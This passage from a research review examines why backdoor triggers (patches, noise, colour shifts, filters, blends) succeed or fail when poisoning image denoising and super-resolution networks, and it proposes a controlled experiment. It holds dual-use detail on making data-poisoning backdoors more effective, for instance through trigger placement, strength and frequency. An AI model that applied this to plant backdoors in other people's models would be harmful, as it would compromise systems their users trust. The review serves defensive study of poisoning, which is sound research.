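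These attacks give some evidence that small local triggers can work on segmentation, though not with the standard classifier settings. As the survey describes them, none uses a whole-image blend, a reflection, a colour shift, a photo filter or Gaussian noise. A whole-image trigger would reach every pixel, so distance would not be a problem, but the network would have to learn which pixels to relabel. NoiseAttack solved a similar problem on YOLOv5 by including noisy images of the other classes with correct labels, and the same method might work here.

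## Why a trigger works on one task and fails on another

A patch made Jiang and colleagues' ESRGAN denoiser produce the bug almost perfectly but barely worked on the same network in super-resolution. There are at least five plausible explanations for differences like this:

- The trigger may be too far from the pixels it has to change.
- It may look like the damage the network is learning to remove.
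- Random changes to the training images may hide it.
- Producing an unrelated picture may compete with the ordinary task.
- The trigger may have too much or too little fine detail for the task.

No published experiment appears to isolate any of these possible causes in an image-to-image network, although some studies of classifiers come close. The training data could also be responsible, because the denoisers were trained on 400 images and the super-resolution models on 100.

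### Reach

Each output pixel of a convolutional network depends only on a limited area of the input, called its receptive field. One 3 × 3 convolution covers a pixel and its immediate neighbours, and each further 3 × 3 layer adds one pixel on every side. In an example from *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), three layers give a receptive field of 7 × 7 pixels.

Jiang and colleagues put a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner of a 128 × 128 image. The bottom right pixel is 112 pixels from the patch both horizontally and vertically, so its receptive field must be at least 225 pixels wide to include any of the patch. *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (Gu and Dong, 2020) gives a width of 703 pixels for RRDBNet, the network used in ESRGAN, which is easily enough. It gives only 75 for EDSR, which would be too narrow for the 128 × 128 image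 but covers all of the 32 × 32 inputs in *BadSR*, where the patch worked well on EDSR.

A pixel inside the field may still have very little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a central pixel affects the output through many paths, while one near the edge has very few. For n layers of k × k convolutions with equal weights, influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve with standard deviation

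√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 100 layers of 3 × 3 convolutions, the receptive field is 201 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the pixels' influence is only about 8 pixels. Quadrupling the number of layers roughly quadruples the width but only doubles the standard deviation. Training can enlarge the area with the most influence, and so can downsampling inside the network. In a segmentation network with a receptive field of 505 × 505 pixels, training enlarged this area from about 100 to 150 pixels across.

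Jiang and colleagues' results do not fit well with the idea that a patch trigger fails because its signal cannot spread far enough across the image. If that were the cause, the backdoor's effect should appear near the patch and fade with distance, and triggers that cover the whole image should work. But in super-resolution, the colour shift and the filter failed on MPRNet even though they reach every pixel. The ESRGAN denoiser also had a target similarity of at least 0.957 with the patch under every weighting, so this kind of network can carry the signal across the image. A super-resolution network might still learn to use a narrower area than a denoiser does, but nobody has published a map of where its triggered outputs go wrong.

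Position may also matter because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so the network needs some clue about which part of the bug belongs at each pixel. Fixed noise has a different local pattern in every place, which the network could use to work out position. A uniform colour shift looks the same everywhere and leaves the network little to use except the image borders. This difference has not been tested as an explanation, but it could help explain why noise was the most reliable of the six triggers in super-resolution, provided that Jiang and colleagues used the same noise each time.

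### Resemblance to ordinary damage

Of the six triggers, Gaussian noise produced the closest copies of the bug in denoising, even though a denoiser learns to remove noise and so might have removed the trigger before responding to it.

A more plausible version of this explanation is that the network confuses ordinary noise with the trigger, which would damage its clean output. The table shows how much SSIM on clean images fell when Jiang and colleagues used the noise trigger with PCGrad:

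| Network | Loss in denoising | Loss in super-resolution |
|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| SCUNet | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| MPRNet | 0.184 | 0.065 |
| MIRNet | 0.218 | 0.063 |
| ESRGAN | 0.320 | −0.010 |

Three networks fit the explanation, but DPIR and SCUNet lost more in super-resolution, where ordinary inputs are not noisy. Resemblance to noise also cannot explain why the patch, which looks nothing like noise, did even more damage to the denoisers on average.

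Comparing a fixed noise trigger with one drawn afresh for each image would test whether the damage comes from the trigger's resemblance to ordinary noise. Suppose ordinary inputs have noise of varying strength. An image with σ = 32 might be an ordinary input, or it might have σ = 25 plus a trigger of σ = 20. If the trigger is fresh noise, the network has almost no way to tell which, yet it has to output the photograph in one case and the bug in the other. With a fixed trigger, it can look for the pattern. If resemblance is the cause, fresh noise should therefore do much more damage than fixed noise.

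### Augmentation and resizing

Training on randomly recoloured images can make a network ignore colour. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) tested this without a backdoor, on networks that first learn from unlabelled images. Removing the usual colour changes from training improved accuracy on a set of flower photographs by 12.75%. This supports Yang and colleagues' untested suspicion that colour augmentation made the colour trigger fail on MASA-SR.

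Geometric changes have been easier to study, at least on classifiers. Turner and colleagues found that random crops and flips during training made a clean-label patch in one corner ineffective, but copies in all four corners worked better. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) reports that CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, lowered a patch's success rate from 100% to 36%, while Mixup did not help. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) found that rotations, resized crops and flips also weakened fixed triggers, but that triggers covering the whole image resisted them.

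Augmentation can also help the attacker, as it did with Li and colleagues' patch. On VGG-19, their blended trigger succeeded only 0.9% of the time after they flipped the image and 1.8% after they shrank it by 4 pixels, but at least 98.7% of the time when training had included random flips and shrinking. The attack's success depends on whether the training images still contain a usable trigger after augmentation.

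Cropping could be far more destructive in restoration tasks, where networks often train on small pieces of large photographs. A 480 × 320 image has 68,129 possible 128 × 128 crops. If a 16 × 16 patch sits in one corner, only 256 of those crops, or about 0.4%, include any of it. The rest would pair an input without the patch with part of the attacker's target picture. Adding the patch after cropping avoids this, but it requires control of training, which an attacker who only publishes a dataset of full-size photographs doesn't have.

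Resizing weakens some triggers more than others. If a developer makes small images for super-resolution by averaging 4 × 4 blocks of a triggered photograph, independent noise of σ = 20 drops to σ = 5, while a uniform colour shift keeps its full strength. The attacks tested so far avoid this problem because they add the trigger directly to the network's input.

None of this explains why the patch succeeded on MIRNet and failed on ESRGAN in the same super-resolution tests, unless the two networks were trained with different augmentation. Jiang and colleagues do not describe any augmentation.

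### Competition with the ordinary task

Learning to output an unrelated picture should disturb a network's ordinary task more than learning one extra class association does. Jiang and colleagues write that the gradients of the backdoor task and the ordinary task commonly conflict, but they do not report how often this happened or whether the conflict depended on the trigger.

If competition is the main problem, a target closer to the correct picture should help every trigger. *BadSR* comes closest to testing this with its disguised targets. The patch had failed on ESRGAN when the target was the bug, but it worked with the disguised targets. However, the two studies differ in other ways, and *BadSR* did not train a network on the unrelated target for comparison, so the effect of the target remains unclear.

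*BadSR* varied only the poisoning rate, using the LIIF network and the BadSR trigger. When the images to poison were chosen at random, raising the rate from 5% to 30% increased the attack success rate from 50% to 90% and lowered clean SSIM from 0.853 to 0.772. Competition would produce this trade-off, but the unpoisoned network scored only 0.822, lower than the network trained with 5% poisoning, so at least one of these figures is doubtful.

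The optimised trigger is the best evidence that competition is not the full explanation. Jiang and colleagues' denoisers learned to produce the same bug from it with an average loss of only 0.003 in clean SSIM. The networks evidently have enough capacity for both tasks when the trigger is easy to recognise.

A hard-to-detect trigger could cause damage that looks like the effect of competition. Suppose a network cannot distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, and training minimises the mean squared error with weights of 0.9 for clean inputs and 0.1 for triggered ones. Its best output for either input is then a blend of 90% photograph and 10% bug. A faint bug in the clean outputs would point to poor detection, whereas a general loss of sharpness would fit competition better, but SSIM alone does not distinguish between them.

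### Fine detail and frequency

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) studied triggers with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to describe an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies edges and fine texture. In ordinary photographs, the strength of the waves falls to roughly a quarter each time the frequency doubles, so unusual fine detail stands out.

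All the triggers they examined, including the patch and a Hello Kitty blend, added high frequencies. The patch does so because it is small and has sharp edges. They argue that the blend does so because combining two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more, but this probably depends on the picture. The transform is linear, so mixing 10% of one ordinary photograph into 90% of another should slightly reduce the typical strength at every frequency, whereas a cartoon with hard outlines could add high frequencies.

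A network can easily detect the extra detail. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on clean images and images altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. On CIFAR-10, it detected 90.5% of patched images and 96.3% of blended ones when given their frequencies, but only 1.4% and 30.9% when given their pixels.

That analysis does not cover the other standard triggers, but independent Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, and a uniform colour shift changes only the lowest frequency. A photo filter mostly changes low frequencies unless it also sharpens the image.

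Fine detail seems to help triggers work on classifiers, but they can work without it. Zeng and colleagues smoothed random patches and photographs and used them as triggers at a poisoning rate of 10%. These triggers succeeded 75.5% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%. A smooth trigger that they optimised succeeded 97.3% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 84.5%.

Super-resolution might depend more on fine detail, since Gu and Dong note that edges and textures contribute more to its performance than colour and brightness do. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' tests, in which noise triggers succeeded and colour and filter triggers were weak on average. It does not fit the result for MASA-SR, where the filter was the best trigger. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose filters that add no high-frequency artefacts.

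Face restoration also counts against a simple rule. Song and colleagues measured how much two of their triggers changed low and high frequencies, as mean squared errors:

| Trigger | Low frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| FIBA | 312.20 | 0.55 |
| AS-FIBA | 35.50 | 0.59 |

Both triggers worked on five of the six networks while leaving fine detail almost unchanged, so restoration networks can learn coarse triggers. AS-FIBA did about as well as FIBA with a much smaller change, but it also adapts the change to each image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency.

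### An experiment to separate the explanations

*Color Matters* (2026) uses the kind of design that would help, because it varies only the trigger's colour and keeps its shape, the poisoning procedure and the training fixed. It studies federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

A similar experiment on restoration would make noisy and shrunken versions of the same sharp photographs. The shrunken images would be enlarged by simple interpolation before they enter the network, so the same architecture could handle both tasks at the same input size. The target, poisoning rate and loss weights would stay fixed. The blend and the reflection would need an overlay unrelated to the target, unlike Jiang and colleagues' versions, which already contained the bug.

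Each trigger would then need several strengths, matched by mean squared error. For errors of 25, 100 and 400, the noise would have σ = 5, 10 and 20, and the colour shift would be 5, 10 and 20 levels in every channel. A 16 × 16 patch in a 128 × 128 image would have to differ from the pixels underneath by 40, 80 and 160 levels. The researchers would train every version with and without augmentation, then make these further changes one at a time:

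| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Move the patch to the centre or copy it to all four corners | The target appears over more of the image |
| Resemblance | Vary the ordinary noise, or compare fixed and fresh noise | Clean output suffers most when the two kinds of noise are hard to distinguish |
| Augmentation | Turn off only the colour changes, or only the cropping and flipping | The colour shift recovers in one case and the patch in the other |
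| Competition | Replace the unrelated target with one closer to the correct picture | Most triggers improve, and clean output suffers less |
| Frequency | Smooth the trigger, then restore its original mean squared error | Success changes although the strength does not |

Repeated runs are essential. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) used 100 trials per setting to compare attacks on classifiers, and a success rate of 80% was still uncertain by about 4 percentage points. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) averaged six runs for each random augmentation it tested.

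Jiang and colleagues' blend and reflection triggers are nearly identical, so the differences between their results give a rough idea of how many runs it would take to compare triggers on restoration tasks. If the differences in super-resolution are due only to chance, target similarity varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and five runs per setting would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 between two triggers. On MIRNet, where the results varied most, it would take about 15 runs per setting.

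Testing six triggers at three strengths on two tasks, with and without augmentation, takes 360 training runs if each combination is run five times. At the speeds Jiang and colleagues report, these runs would take about two days for DPIR and 15 days for ESRGAN on one graphics card, before the changes in the table.
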